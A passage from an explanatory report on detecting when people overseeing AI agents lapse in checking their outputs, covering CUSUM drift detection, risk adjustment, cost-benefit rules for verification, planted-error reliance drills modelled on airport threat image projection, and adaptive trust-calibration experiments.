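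Estimating the baseline can make the false alarm rate unreliable even with far more data. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied a CUSUM that should have raised a false alarm every 100 observations on average. When they estimated the baseline mean from past data, the actual average interval varied substantially from one estimate to another, even with 1,000 past observations. Their example uses normally distributed measurements, each of which carries more information than a yes-or-no record of whether someone checked.

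Choosing a threshold that gives the right interval between false alarms, averaged over all possible baselines, doesn't solve this. A few baselines produce very long intervals, which pull up the average and hide the many short ones. Gandy and Kvaløy found that the usual correction could even lower the threshold and make short intervals more common. The average is also of little use to our operator, who has only one baseline for the whole morning.

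Their remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Here, the software would draw 30 outputs at random, with replacement, from the original 30 and treat them as a substitute baseline. It would then calculate how far the threshold based on this substitute falls short of the threshold needed if the true rate were 60 percent. After repeating this many times, it would raise the real threshold enough to cover the shortfall in, say, 90 percent of the draws.

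Gandy and Kvaløy report that their adjustment delays detection only modestly. The delay is much longer with 30 yes-or-no observations. For an operator whose true rate is 50 percent, the threshold would have to rise to about 5.5 to bring false alarms back to roughly one in 200 outputs. Detecting a fall to 35 percent would then take about 40 outputs instead of 20.

Manufacturers face a similar problem when they make only a small batch of a product. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) tested baselines of 25, 50 and 100 groups of measurements for these short runs. It recommends at least 100 groups if the manufacturer needs a firm guarantee about false alarms. The developer makes only 120 decisions in her morning, so a baseline of 100 would leave 20 to monitor.

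### Borrowing from earlier sessions

One way to strengthen the baseline is to combine the start of today's session with the operator's history. Suppose that over many earlier sessions she checked 55 percent of outputs on average at the start, and her underlying rate typically varied by about seven percentage points from one session to another. Statistically, that history is worth about 50 additional outputs, of which she checked 27.5. The combined estimate is

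(18 + 27.5) / (30 + 50) = 57 percent

with a 95 percent interval of about 46 to 68 percent. The interval is now 22 points wide instead of 35.

More history would help only up to a point, because the operator's rate varies from day to day. A thousand earlier sessions could give a precise estimate of her long-run average, but they couldn't show whether today is one of her more careful days. The more her rate varies between sessions, the less weight her history should get. If her rate didn't vary at all, the software could treat all her earlier sessions as one long baseline.

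The combined estimate also pulls an unusual day towards the average. An operator who starts at 90 percent because she is working on a payment system would get a baseline well below 90, and the monitor would respond more slowly if her checking slipped. The software can reduce this problem by using only earlier sessions with similar work and the same model version, though there may be few of them.

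Hospitals often have more time to establish a baseline than a session monitor does. In an example from *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), software sets a simulated hospital's target from the failure rate of patients treated in the first year of the study. Using a year of data is practical there because monitoring continues for longer than that, but a session monitor has to start within the hour.

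### Adjusting for difficulty and stakes

A surgeon who takes on sicker patients will have more deaths even if their skill hasn't declined. Risk-adjusted CUSUMs account for this by giving each patient a separate expected probability of death. The method also applies to checking AI outputs when each request has its own expected probability of going unchecked, *pₜ*, based on the kind of request. *pₜ* contains the same information as the expected rate used earlier to separate drift from a change in the work.

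In the formula that Steiner and Woodall give, *R* is the factor by which the odds have to rise to count as a change. In our terms:

- An unchecked output adds ln[ *R* / (1 − *pₜ* + *R* *pₜ*) ].
- A checked output adds ln[ 1 / (1 − *pₜ* + *R* *pₜ*) ].

If checking falls from 60 to 35 percent, the odds of leaving an output unchecked rise from 0.67 to 1.86, so *R* is 2.79. When *pₜ* is 0.40 for every output, the formula gives the same values as before, 0.49 and −0.54.

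In her first half-hour, the developer in the running example checked 15 of 16 consequential requests and one of four trivial ones. At those rates, an unchecked consequential request adds 0.92 to the sum and an unchecked trivial one adds 0.17. Reaching a threshold of 3 would take at least four unchecked consequential requests or at least 18 unchecked trivial ones. A morning that ends with a long series of typo corrections would therefore be much less likely to trigger the monitor.

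Leaving out such an adjustment can move the false alarm rate far from its target. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* simulated charts that should have raised one false alarm per 400 observations. Unadjusted charts raised one anywhere from every 267 to every 443 observations, while adjusted charts stayed close to 400.

Adjustment helps only if the expected probabilities are right. The developer's figure for trivial requests comes from four observations, and the software would need even more data to allow for the length of a change, the programming language, or the time since she last worked on that file. The mix of requests still matters after adjustment. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that false alarms became less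 frequent as patients' average risk rose. A threshold tuned on a typical mix of requests may therefore be wrong on a day with an unusual mix.

The amount a skipped check adds to the sum depends on how surprising it is, not how dangerous, so stakes need separate treatment. If the operator has never opened folders before deleting them, another unchecked deletion adds almost nothing, even if it is dangerous. The employer could give deletions a larger weight, but the sum would then no longer measure the evidence for a change, and the threshold would have to come from fresh simulations. A second CUSUM for high-stakes requests alone is easier to interpret, but with perhaps ten such requests in a morning, it would often detect a change too late or not at all.

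### Combining several signals

If the verification rate alone provides too little data, a monitor can also use review time, edits or questions. The simplest approach is to give each signal its own CUSUM and respond when any of them reaches its threshold. But the false alarms then add up, so three independent detectors that each produce a false alarm every 220 outputs would together produce one about every 73.

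A single CUSUM can instead combine the signals by adding the evidence from all of them at each output. This would speed up detection if the signals provided independent evidence, but they probably don't, because opening a file takes time and a skipped check therefore usually shortens the review as well. In the extreme case where the second signal repeats the first, every step of the sum doubles, and false alarms at a threshold of 3 come about every 40 outputs instead of every 220. The software therefore has to estimate from earlier sessions how the signals are correlated, which again takes more data than a single morning provides.

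A third option is to wait until two different signals agree. This reduces false alarms but delays detection and misses any change that affects only one signal. For example, an operator might keep opening files out of habit but close them after a second.

Combining signals also doesn't reveal the cause of a change. *TRACE* argues that standard detectors can show that something has drifted, but not whether the drift began in the person, the AI or the software that connects them. It proposes recording states, decisions and actions separately for each. For the developer's session, that would mean logging the model version and the agent's test results alongside her clicks.

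*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity in clinical AI systems whose outputs are graded by a second AI model, the "judge". It proposes a CUSUM on how often clinicians disagree with the judge in random audits. Rising disagreement could mean that the judge, the clinical system or the mix of cases has changed. The paper therefore recommends that a signal lead to a review of all three, and it warns against switching the judge off automatically, because the judge may itself be a safeguard. Similarly, an employer who gets a signal about the developer should check the agent before deciding that she is the problem.

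### Experience with surgeons and hospitals

Among people whose individual performance has been monitored with a CUSUM, surgeons are the best studied. In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall simulated charts for surgeons whose patients had an expected 5 percent risk of dying. With a threshold of 2.9 and *R* set at 2, a surgeon who performed exactly as expected would get a false alarm about every 1,300 patients. Our operator's threshold is similar, at 3, but gives a false alarm every 220 outputs. She leaves 40 percent of outputs unchecked even on a good day, so each output moves her sum a lot. An employer therefore can't copy a threshold from surgery or from another team.

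In the simulations, the method was also slow to detect small changes. When the death rate rose from 10 to 12.5 percent after the hundredth patient, only 12 percent of charts were above their limit at the two-hundredth. Tuning the chart to a change of that size would have raised the figure to just 15 percent. When a surgeon's true rate was 2 percent from the beginning instead of the expected 1 percent, 32 percent of charts were above the limit after 200 patients. Unchecked outputs are much more common than deaths in surgery, which helps when monitoring a session, but a session with 200 outputs would already be long.

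*Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* applied CUSUMs to records of actual operations. The study charted how long surgeons took to operate and how often they damaged a nerve to the voice box, updating each chart after every procedure. For surgeon A's operating times, both a classical chart and a newly designed one stayed within their limits. For surgeon B, the classical chart also raised no signal, but the new one signalled at the 52nd, 70th, 124th and 134th procedures, so whether the record warranted investigation depended on the chart's design.

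Hubig and colleagues tested how much a chart can detect when there are few cases. They simulated hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 patients a year for a given measure of quality. The larger two figures are close to the number of outputs in a working session. Most of the simulated charts had little power to detect a deterioration, and in small hospitals most failed to signal within the year. In the most favourable case, the chart caught over 99 percent of deteriorations, but this was for a problem that normally affects about 19 percent of patients, with odds that tripled and a permitted false alarm probability of 5 percent.

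With very few cases, even the false alarm rate was hard to control. The CUSUM can only take certain values, so there may be no threshold that gives the desired rate. For a rare complication in the smallest hospitals, about 15 percent of unchanged processes triggered a signal, although the target was at most 5 percent. For one group of low-risk patients, the simulation produced a threshold of zero, so the chart signalled at every patient. A session monitor that followed only folder deletions could easily have the same problem.

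These studies support using CUSUMs on individual people if the change is large and there are enough cases. They don't show how well a CUSUM would detect a change in how people check AI outputs. Hospitals can also estimate expected risk from the records of thousands of patients treated by other surgeons. A death or a damaged nerve is a bad outcome in itself, whereas an unchecked output may be correct.

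### The Autopilot Risk Score

*AI Autopilot Risk* (Bhatnagar, 2026) proposes a design close to the monitor described here, software that would identify when people have begun to accept AI outputs with less scrutiny. The disclosure appeared in February 2026 on Technical Disclosure Commons, a site where inventors make their ideas public.

The software would continuously record response times, acceptance patterns, dwell time and engagement during the session, and combine them into an "Autopilot Risk Score" for the current state of oversight. When the score rose too high, the software would try to restore the operator's attention without disrupting her work. Bhatnagar suggests using it with any AI model, for example in workplace assistants, cybersecurity centres and financial review.

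The abstract describes an invention but gives no formula for the score. It also reports no evaluation: there is no false alarm rate, detection delay or comparison with planted errors. Response time, dwell time and acceptance are closely related, since an operator who approves at a glance changes all three. A score that added them up would count the same evidence several times and raise false alarms more often than its designer expected.

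## Telling lapsed checking from justified reliance

Even a perfect detector could show only that an operator now checks less than she did at the start of the session. The third premise in the case for monitoring is that she also checks worse and lets through errors she should have caught. To test this premise, an employer must know how much checking the work needs and which errors she misses.

### When a check is worth making

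A check is worth making if

chance of an error × cost of the error × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check

Suppose a bad output costs $200 if nobody catches it, a check finds 80 percent of bad outputs, and each check costs $5 of the operator's time. If 5 percent of outputs are bad, a check saves an average of 0.05 × $200 × 0.8 = $8, which is more than it costs. If only 2 percent are bad, it saves $3.20, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is about 3.1 percent. An operator whose agent improves from 5 percent bad outputs to 2 percent would be right to stop checking.

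She would still miss errors. At an error rate of 2 percent, 100 unchecked outputs contain two errors on average, which cost $400. Checking all 100 would take $500 of her time, and the errors she overlooked would cost another $80. A missed error is therefore poor evidence of complacency. Moray and Inagaki made the related objection in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

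*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* instead compares how people monitor a flight simulation with one automated task against the best possible monitoring strategy. Applying the model to earlier experimental data showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently. But in this model the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the rule above it depends on the error rate. Whether less checking counts as justified can therefore depend on the model.

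People can also check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) put seven language models through 74 scenarios, and in 32 of them the best choice was not to test. In one scenario, testing a source cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran the test. One of those six made the best possible decisions afterward, so the wasteful check could not be detected from those decisions alone. The study tested AI models, but the same comparison of cost and benefit applies to people.

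For the developer in the running example, the answer depends on the request. Suppose a deletion has a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, a wrong deletion destroys $2,000 of work, and reading the folder's name costs her 25 cents of time and catches 90 percent of mistakes. Reading the name then avoids an average loss of $9. On these figures, she should have read request 112 even though the agent gets 99.5 percent of deletions right.

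She also has to estimate the error rate from experience. If the agent had deleted ten folders that morning without a mistake, its true error rate for deletions could still plausibly be as high as 26 percent. A morning of good work can justify skipping checks on common, low-stakes requests long before it justifies skipping them on rare, high-stakes ones.

The rule can also give different answers for an operator and her employer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a code change as a cost-benefit decision, which becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Those consequences may be remote only for the operator. If the employer loses $200 from an error but the operator bears only $50 of it, a check at a 5 percent error rate saves her $2 and costs her $5. She would skip the check, although her employer would want her to do it.

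Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, analyse this conflict mathematically. In their model, a worker who has handed a task to an AI chooses how much effort *s* to spend on checking. Her net gain from checking is

(1 − *pₐ*) × [(*b* + *ℓ*)*p*<sub>w</sub> − *C*<sub>w</sub>] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*<sub>v</sub>(*s*)

Here 1 − *pₐ* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *φ*(*s*) is the chance that her effort reveals the error, and *C*<sub>v</sub>(*s*) is the cost of checking. The bracket is the value to her of finding an error. It equals *b* + *ℓ*, the difference between success and failure, multiplied by *p*<sub>w</sub>, her own chance of getting the task right, minus *C*<sub>w</sub>, the cost of redoing it. This is the same as the rule above, except that finding an error is worth less if fixing it takes a lot of work or may fail.

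The institution values success and failure differently from the worker. In the paper's main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. As a result, some workers delegate more and check less than the institution would like, although none of them is tired, biased or mistaken about the AI. Huang and colleagues also show that a small change in a worker's ability can make her switch abruptly from doing a task herself to delegating it, so a sudden change in a log doesn't prove a lapse. However, the model treats each task separately, so it can't represent attention that fades during a morning.

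### Sensitivity and threshold

The cost rule determines whether the operator should check an output, but it doesn't measure how well she judges the outputs she checks. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat this judgment as a signal detection problem, as do Gaube and colleagues in their account of monitoring. Sensitivity, as before, is her ability to tell the two kinds of output apart. Her threshold, or criterion, is how suspicious an output has to look before she rejects it.

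Telling lapsed checking from justified reliance takes two measurements. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers who use AI, identifies them as how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The second measurement alone would give a perfect score to someone who rejected everything.

Suppose 10 percent of an agent's outputs are bad. At first, the operator rejects 80 percent of the bad outputs and 20 percent of the good ones. Of every 100 outputs, she accepts 2 bad and 72 good, or 74 in total. The table shows three ways she could come to miss 40 percent of bad outputs instead of 20.

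| | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | All outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 74.0% |
| Her sensitivity falls | 60% | 20% | 76.0% |
| Only her threshold shifts | 60% | 8% | 86.8% |
| She accepts a quarter of outputs unread | 60% | 15% | 80.5% |

Her acceptance rate barely changes when her sensitivity falls, because it depends mostly on the good outputs, which she treats as before. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, an analyst would need about 7,400 outputs from each period to reliably distinguish 76 percent from 74, but only about 150 to distinguish 87 percent from 74. A monitor that tracks acceptance is therefore much better at detecting a shift in threshold, which may be harmless, than a loss of sensitivity.

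To see why it may be harmless, suppose that rejecting a good output wastes $22 of work. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the standard model, in which a person compares how probable the evidence is for a bad output with how probable it is for a good one. She should reject the output when the ratio of these probabilities exceeds

*β* = (share of good outputs / share of bad outputs) × (cost of rejecting a good one / cost of accepting a bad one)

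With 10 percent bad outputs, *β* is 9 × 22/200, or about 1, and the operator's initial rates of 80 and 20 percent are the best she can achieve with her sensitivity. If the agent improves until only 4 percent of its outputs are bad, *β* rises to about 2.6, and her best rates become 60 and 8 percent, as in the table's third row. She then misses twice the share of errors, but only 1.6 errors per 100 outputs get past her instead of 2. The shift saves about $90 per 100 outputs compared with keeping the old threshold, but it would cost about $160 if the agent had not improved.

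People tend to move their thresholds too little when error rates and payoffs change. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews this "sluggish beta" in tasks from industrial inspection to reading dental images. If people do the same when checking AI outputs, an operator who was responding only to a better agent would probably stop short of 60 and 8 percent. A shift that reached those figures would then suggest another influence, such as hurry.

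A loss of sensitivity is harder to defend, because she catches fewer errors without accepting any more of the good outputs. The only possible benefit is the time she saves. When 10 percent of outputs are bad, the extra missed errors cost $4 per output, so reading less carefully could still be worthwhile if it saved her more than $4 worth of time per output.

The last row is closest to what a falling verification rate suggests, which is an operator who reads some outputs as well as ever and skips the rest. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* includes such lapses in its model. Over time, participants had more lapses and became less likely to guess that a signal was present, but their judgements also became less noisy. These changes partly cancelled out and affected participants' responses only modestly.

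In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar separation for people who answer a question themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Suppose an operator and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI has a 90 percent chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 40 percent chance on each of the other 40. Someone who could tell the two groups apart would follow the AI only on the 60 and get 78 right on average, while someone who always followed the AI would get 70.

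Our operator follows the AI on 80 questions picked at random and gets 62 right. The best possible score when following the AI 80 times is 74. Of her 16 lost answers, four therefore come from relying on the AI too often and 12 from failing to see when it is likely to be right. Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the AI less would address only the smaller loss. The method suits a doctor who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but the developer has no prior answer of her own to compare with request 112.

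### Reliance drills

To know how many bad outputs an operator rejects, somebody has to know which outputs are bad. The direct way is to plant errors. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose doing this as a routine exercise, modelled on the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. A reliance drill has five steps:

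1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** Investigators choose mistakes that are not too obvious but serious enough to matter. They can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to mislead. Given such an instruction, GPT-4o Mini named the wrong heart condition for a patient's symptoms, a question it typically answers correctly.
2. **Assess the risk.** An unannounced drill during real work is the most realistic. If investigators can't be sure of stopping it before it does harm, they should use a training environment.
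3. **Run the drill.** The operator passes if she recognises and rejects the mistake.
4. **Look for collateral harm.** Investigators correct any damage, debrief the operator and watch for anxiety or excessive distrust of the AI.
5. **Correct overreliance.** They start with a warning and move on to training if the problem continues. If many people fail, they change the work itself or remove the AI.

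In Hunter and colleagues' medical example, an AI drafts replies to patients' emails, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a small but important medical mistake. The email system blocks every message during a drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a reply is urgent. Hunter and colleagues rule out real-world drills for nuclear command and control.

They count someone as over-reliant if she tries to follow the AI's advice on a problem that she would solve better alone. A single failed drill can't establish that. An operator who consistently catches 80 percent of errors will fail about one drill in five even if her checking hasn't changed. Mitchell and colleagues call missed planted errors direct evidence of degraded judgement, but a miss alone doesn't show that her judgement has got worse. Showing that takes enough planted errors to estimate her catch rate at two different times.

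Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions alone, with AI help, or with AI help plus one or two drills and feedback. They report no results from drills. The trial could show whether drills reduce overreliance across a group, but one or two drills per student would provide almost no evidence of whether a particular student's checking had declined.

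### Threat image projection in airports

Airports have much more experience with planted errors. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. The screener inspecting the images presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item. The system immediately shows whether the item was a projection, and if it was, she inspects the bag again without it. Her hit rate is the share of projected items she detects. In the European Union, screeners below a set hit rate must have extra training.

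Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 projections to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many projections it takes to measure a screener. They randomly split each screener's results in half and calculated how closely the halves agreed across screeners. From this they estimated reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people.

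A reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for a first indication, required 93 projections per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when the result has consequences for the person, required between 357 and 728. The average screener saw 345 in half a year.

The required number grew because screeners' hit rates became more alike. The average rose over the four years, which left little room to tell good screeners from very good ones. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, and they recommend replacing easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

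They also asked whether the hit rate on projections reflects how well screeners detect real objects. The airport regularly sent people through security with hidden weapons or dummy bombs, and screeners found 79 percent of these items in about 1,180 tests. Screeners whose hit rate on projections was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise a detection rate of 79 percent to about 85 percent.

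This is good evidence that planted errors measure something relevant to real detection, but weaker evidence for using them to monitor people within a session. Buser and colleagues compared different people and averaged each person's hit rate over up to six months before and after a covert test. The result can't show that a screener who misses more projections this hour is also missing more real weapons this hour.

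CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a Swiss research centre's newsletter, describes a study of projection data in which screeners' detection dropped by 2 percent after ten minutes under high workload and then declined faster as the shift went on. A session monitor should detect this kind of decline, which was observed in professionals at work. But unlike the developer, screeners face a steady stream of images.

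Hit rates alone also can't separate sensitivity from threshold. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend measures of sensitivity for projection data instead, but these require the false alarm rate. Buser and colleagues didn't have that rate because the system recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags contained too much liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out.

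An employer who plants errors in AI outputs has the same problem. In the worked case, all three declines lower the operator's hit rate to 60 percent, including the shift that would be ideal if the agent had improved. The employer therefore also has to find out whether the agent's own error rate has changed and how often the operator rejects good outputs, for example by having a second person check a sample of her rejections.

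### How many planted errors it takes

Suppose an employer wants to know whether an operator's catch rate has fallen from 80 to 60 percent. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80 percent power) with a 5 percent chance of reporting a change when there was none. The number of planted errors required in each period is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

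or about 80. Comparing the start of a session with its end would take about 160, but the developer handles only 120 requests all morning.

Spreading out the planted errors takes a long time. At the airport, projections appeared in 2.9 percent of images. At that rate, planting 80 errors would take about 2,760 requests, or 23 of the developer's mornings, for each of the two periods. At Hunter and colleagues' rate of one in 1,000, it would take 80,000 emails. A larger fall in her catch rate is easier to detect. If it halved from 80 to 40 percent, about 20 planted errors per period would be enough, but that is still 40 in a morning of 120 requests.

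Planting only a few errors leaves too much to chance. If an employer planted five errors early in the session and five late, an operator whose catch rate had fallen from 80 to 60 percent would still catch at least as many late errors as early ones more than a third of the time.

Pooling data across people solves part of the problem. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends aggregating data even to assess one screener, and a group reaches 80 planted errors much faster than one person does. Forty operators with two planted errors each in their first half-hour and two in their last would provide 80 per period. The results could show that checking declines across the group and how much the decline varies with the type of work. With more than two errors per person in each period, they could also test the premise directly by showing whether the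 people whose verification rate falls most also lose the most in catch rate.

After such a study, a monitor could track one operator's verification rate and use planted errors only for occasional confirmation. Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Hunter and colleagues report such a study, and it would be expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes the general dilemma as a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and tests with people, which are resource-intensive.

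### Objections to planted errors

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of projections onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent of those onto bags. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws rather than for weapons.

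The artificiality of planted errors matters less for detecting drift than for measuring an operator's overall skill. If the errors are equally artificial at nine and at noon, a fall in her catch rate still shows that something has changed. But artificial errors can hide a decline, because a tired operator may notice a crude mistake while missing a subtle one. Buser and colleagues found that screeners detected a larger share of projections than of real items in covert tests, so a high score on planted errors shouldn't reassure an employer much.

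A planted error could also do real damage. If the error is a command, the software can withhold it even if the developer clicks "approve". False information is harder to contain. If the agent falsely tells her that a folder is unused, she may delete it by hand or repeat the claim to a colleague before anyone corrects her. Airport screeners learn at once when an item is a projection, and a drill for AI outputs would need a similarly quick correction.

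Drills affect trust partly through morale. Hunter and colleagues worry that staff will feel anxious if someone may trick them at any moment, and that some will switch to AI tools that don't use drills. In an earlier draft, they also expected some doctors to consider the drills unwarranted and reject the findings.

Planted errors also change how much trust the AI deserves. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's outputs are bad, too few to justify the $5 check from the earlier example. If the employer plants errors in another 2.9 percent and holds the operator responsible for missing them, the error rate she faces rises to about 5 percent, and checking becomes worthwhile for her. A high catch rate would then show that she responds sensibly to being tested, but not how she would check without the test or whether the extra checking was worth its cost to the employer.

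For the same reason, she may be vigilant only while she expects planted errors. People are better at detecting targets that appear more often, and one purpose of threat image projection is to exploit this. An employer may welcome the effect as a way to maintain vigilance, but has to allow for it when measuring ordinary checking. Drills held only in an announced week would measure how well the operator can check, which may be much better than how well she usually does.

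Planting errors unpredictably and at a constant rate throughout the session reduces this problem, since her expectations would then be about the same early and late. But it may also lead people to treat the planted errors as the only ones they need to catch. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. They therefore recommend keeping the covert tests with real objects.

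Auditing real outputs avoids most of these objections. A second person would independently check a random sample from early and late in many sessions, including outputs that the operator accepted, and record which ones were bad. The errors would be representative, and nobody would have to deceive the operator. But to find 80 errors in each period, the auditor would have to check about 800 outputs per period if 10 percent are bad, and about 4,000 if 2 percent are bad. The results would also come too late to protect anyone during the session.

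## Whether acting on the signals improves oversight

If a monitor detects at half past eleven that the developer in the running example has stopped checking properly, it could suggest a break, show her more information or ask for a second confirmation before a deletion. The fifth premise is that a response like this helps her catch more errors.

A detector is justified only if help triggered by its signals works better than the same help given all the time or at random moments, so comparing it with no help is not enough. The help should also reduce the number of wrong outputs the reviewer accepts without making them reject more good ones, and it should keep working once they are used to it.

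Researchers have tested help that depends on the operator's state, which they call "adaptive trust calibration". *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* explains that earlier systems displayed their reliability constantly, which can add to the operator's workload. Later systems display it only at selected times.

### Warnings triggered by behaviour

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, used people's behaviour as the trigger. In their online experiment, participants flew a simulated drone to inspect a road for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could leave the inspection to the drone or examine the photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 percent of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy fell to 50 percent, as an on-screen indicator showed. The instructions gave 75 percent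 as the average accuracy of manual inspection.

During the storm, the software counted every choice of automatic inspection as overtrust. It warned participants who had also made that choice at either of the previous two checkpoints. The warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea," depending on the group. A fifth group received no warning.

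Only the written message clearly worked better than no warning. People who received it inspected 63 percent of the later stormy checkpoints by hand, while people who got no warning inspected 22 percent. The *d′* for potholes, measured for the person and drone together, was 0.92 with the message and 0.38 without a warning. People who received the message also got 72 percent of inspections right, compared with 60 percent for those who got no warning, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups.

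This gain is about what one would expect from people doing more inspections by hand instead of leaving them to the drone. Manual inspections at these checkpoints were about 88 percent correct, and the drone was right half the time. At those rates, doing 22 percent of inspections by hand gives 58 percent correct overall, and doing 63 percent by hand gives 74 percent. The message led people to do more inspections themselves, but they may not have checked the drone's results any more carefully.

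A monitor that compares people's behaviour with the start of the session would have missed this problem, because the drone became much worse while their behaviour hardly changed. People without warnings did 15 percent of inspections by hand in good weather and 22 percent in the storm, which was not a significant difference. Okamura and Yamada's software could detect the overtrust only because they gave it the drone's true accuracy and assumed that people would do better by hand. The developer's employer rarely knows how accurate the AI or the developer would be on a particular request.

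The software also gave no warnings in good weather, so the experiment had no false alarms, which a drift detector can't guarantee. Manual inspection was always the better choice in the storm, so a constant message might have worked just as well there, but no group received warnings at every checkpoint or at random ones. The session lasted at most eight and a half minutes. The analysis leaves out 78 of the 194 people who started, because they steered the drone off the route and inspected too few checkpoints.

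### Cues triggered by a prediction

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, compared their method, Pred-RC, with random timing. For each of 60 distorted images of letters and numbers, participants chose whether to transcribe it themselves or give it to an AI. Before each choice, the Pred-RC software decided whether to display the AI's confidence.

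Pred-RC predicts how likely the person is to use the AI, once with the confidence figure and once without it. It then compares each prediction with the AI's chance of success:

gap = | chance that the person uses the AI − chance that the AI succeeds |

Pred-RC shows the figure if doing so would sufficiently narrow the gap between the AI's chance of success and the predicted chance that the participant will use the AI. For one image, the AI had an 85 percent chance of success. The predicted chance of use was 66 percent with the figure and 35 percent without it. Pred-RC showed the figure because it would narrow the gap from about 50 points to about 20.

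Fukuchi and Yamada trained the prediction model on the choices of 151 people who saw the confidence figure for a random selection of images. These people also served as the comparison group. The fewer figures they saw, the worse they were at giving the AI the images it could solve. Among 52 new participants who used Pred-RC, the number of figures made little difference. Well-timed figures thus seem able to replace a larger number of randomly timed ones. People did about as well with Pred-RC as when they saw the figure for every image, so its advantage over constant display is fewer interruptions.

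Fukuchi and Yamada did not assign people to the two groups at random, because they had collected the comparison data earlier. Participants also chose whether to give the AI an image before they saw its answer, and they could not correct that answer, so the study measured delegation, not whether people catch errors. Giving the AI an image it could solve counted as the right decision even if the person could have solved it too.

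The predictions could also be badly wrong. One participant gave the AI three images, saw it fail each time and stopped using it. Two images later, the model still predicted a 96 percent chance that this person would use the AI. An employer who wanted such a model for a coding agent would need many recorded sessions with that agent, and probably new ones after each major update.

### Explanations and pauses triggered by trust ratings

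Asking people is a simpler way to learn whether they trust an AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had participants rate their trust in an assistant from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. The simulated assistant was right 71 percent of the time, or 64 percent in a version that overstated its confidence.

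The trust ratings predicted mistakes. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

When a participant's trust was above 8, the assistant added reasons why its answer might be wrong. This made participants accept wrong advice 10 to 23 percent less often at those moments and improved the accuracy of their final decisions by 8 to 20 percent. When trust was below 5, the assistant argued for its answer instead, which made participants reject correct advice 13 to 31 percent less often. The sum of the two kinds of error fell in both cases, so people had not just become more suspicious or more trusting. The method also helped people working with a real language model, whose acceptance of wrong advice at high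 trust fell from 56 to 42 percent.

Constant explanations were less useful. When the overconfident assistant always added reasons to doubt its answer, people with high trust did worse than with no explanations. They may have stopped reading text that appeared every time. If so, explanations at random moments might work as well as those at moments of high trust, but Srinivasan and Thomason did not test random timing.

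They also tried a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing an interface to make people think before they accept advice. Participants with high trust had to wait ten seconds before giving their final answer. Overreliance fell compared with no pause, but the study had no comparison group that paused every time. For people with low trust, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking made little difference.

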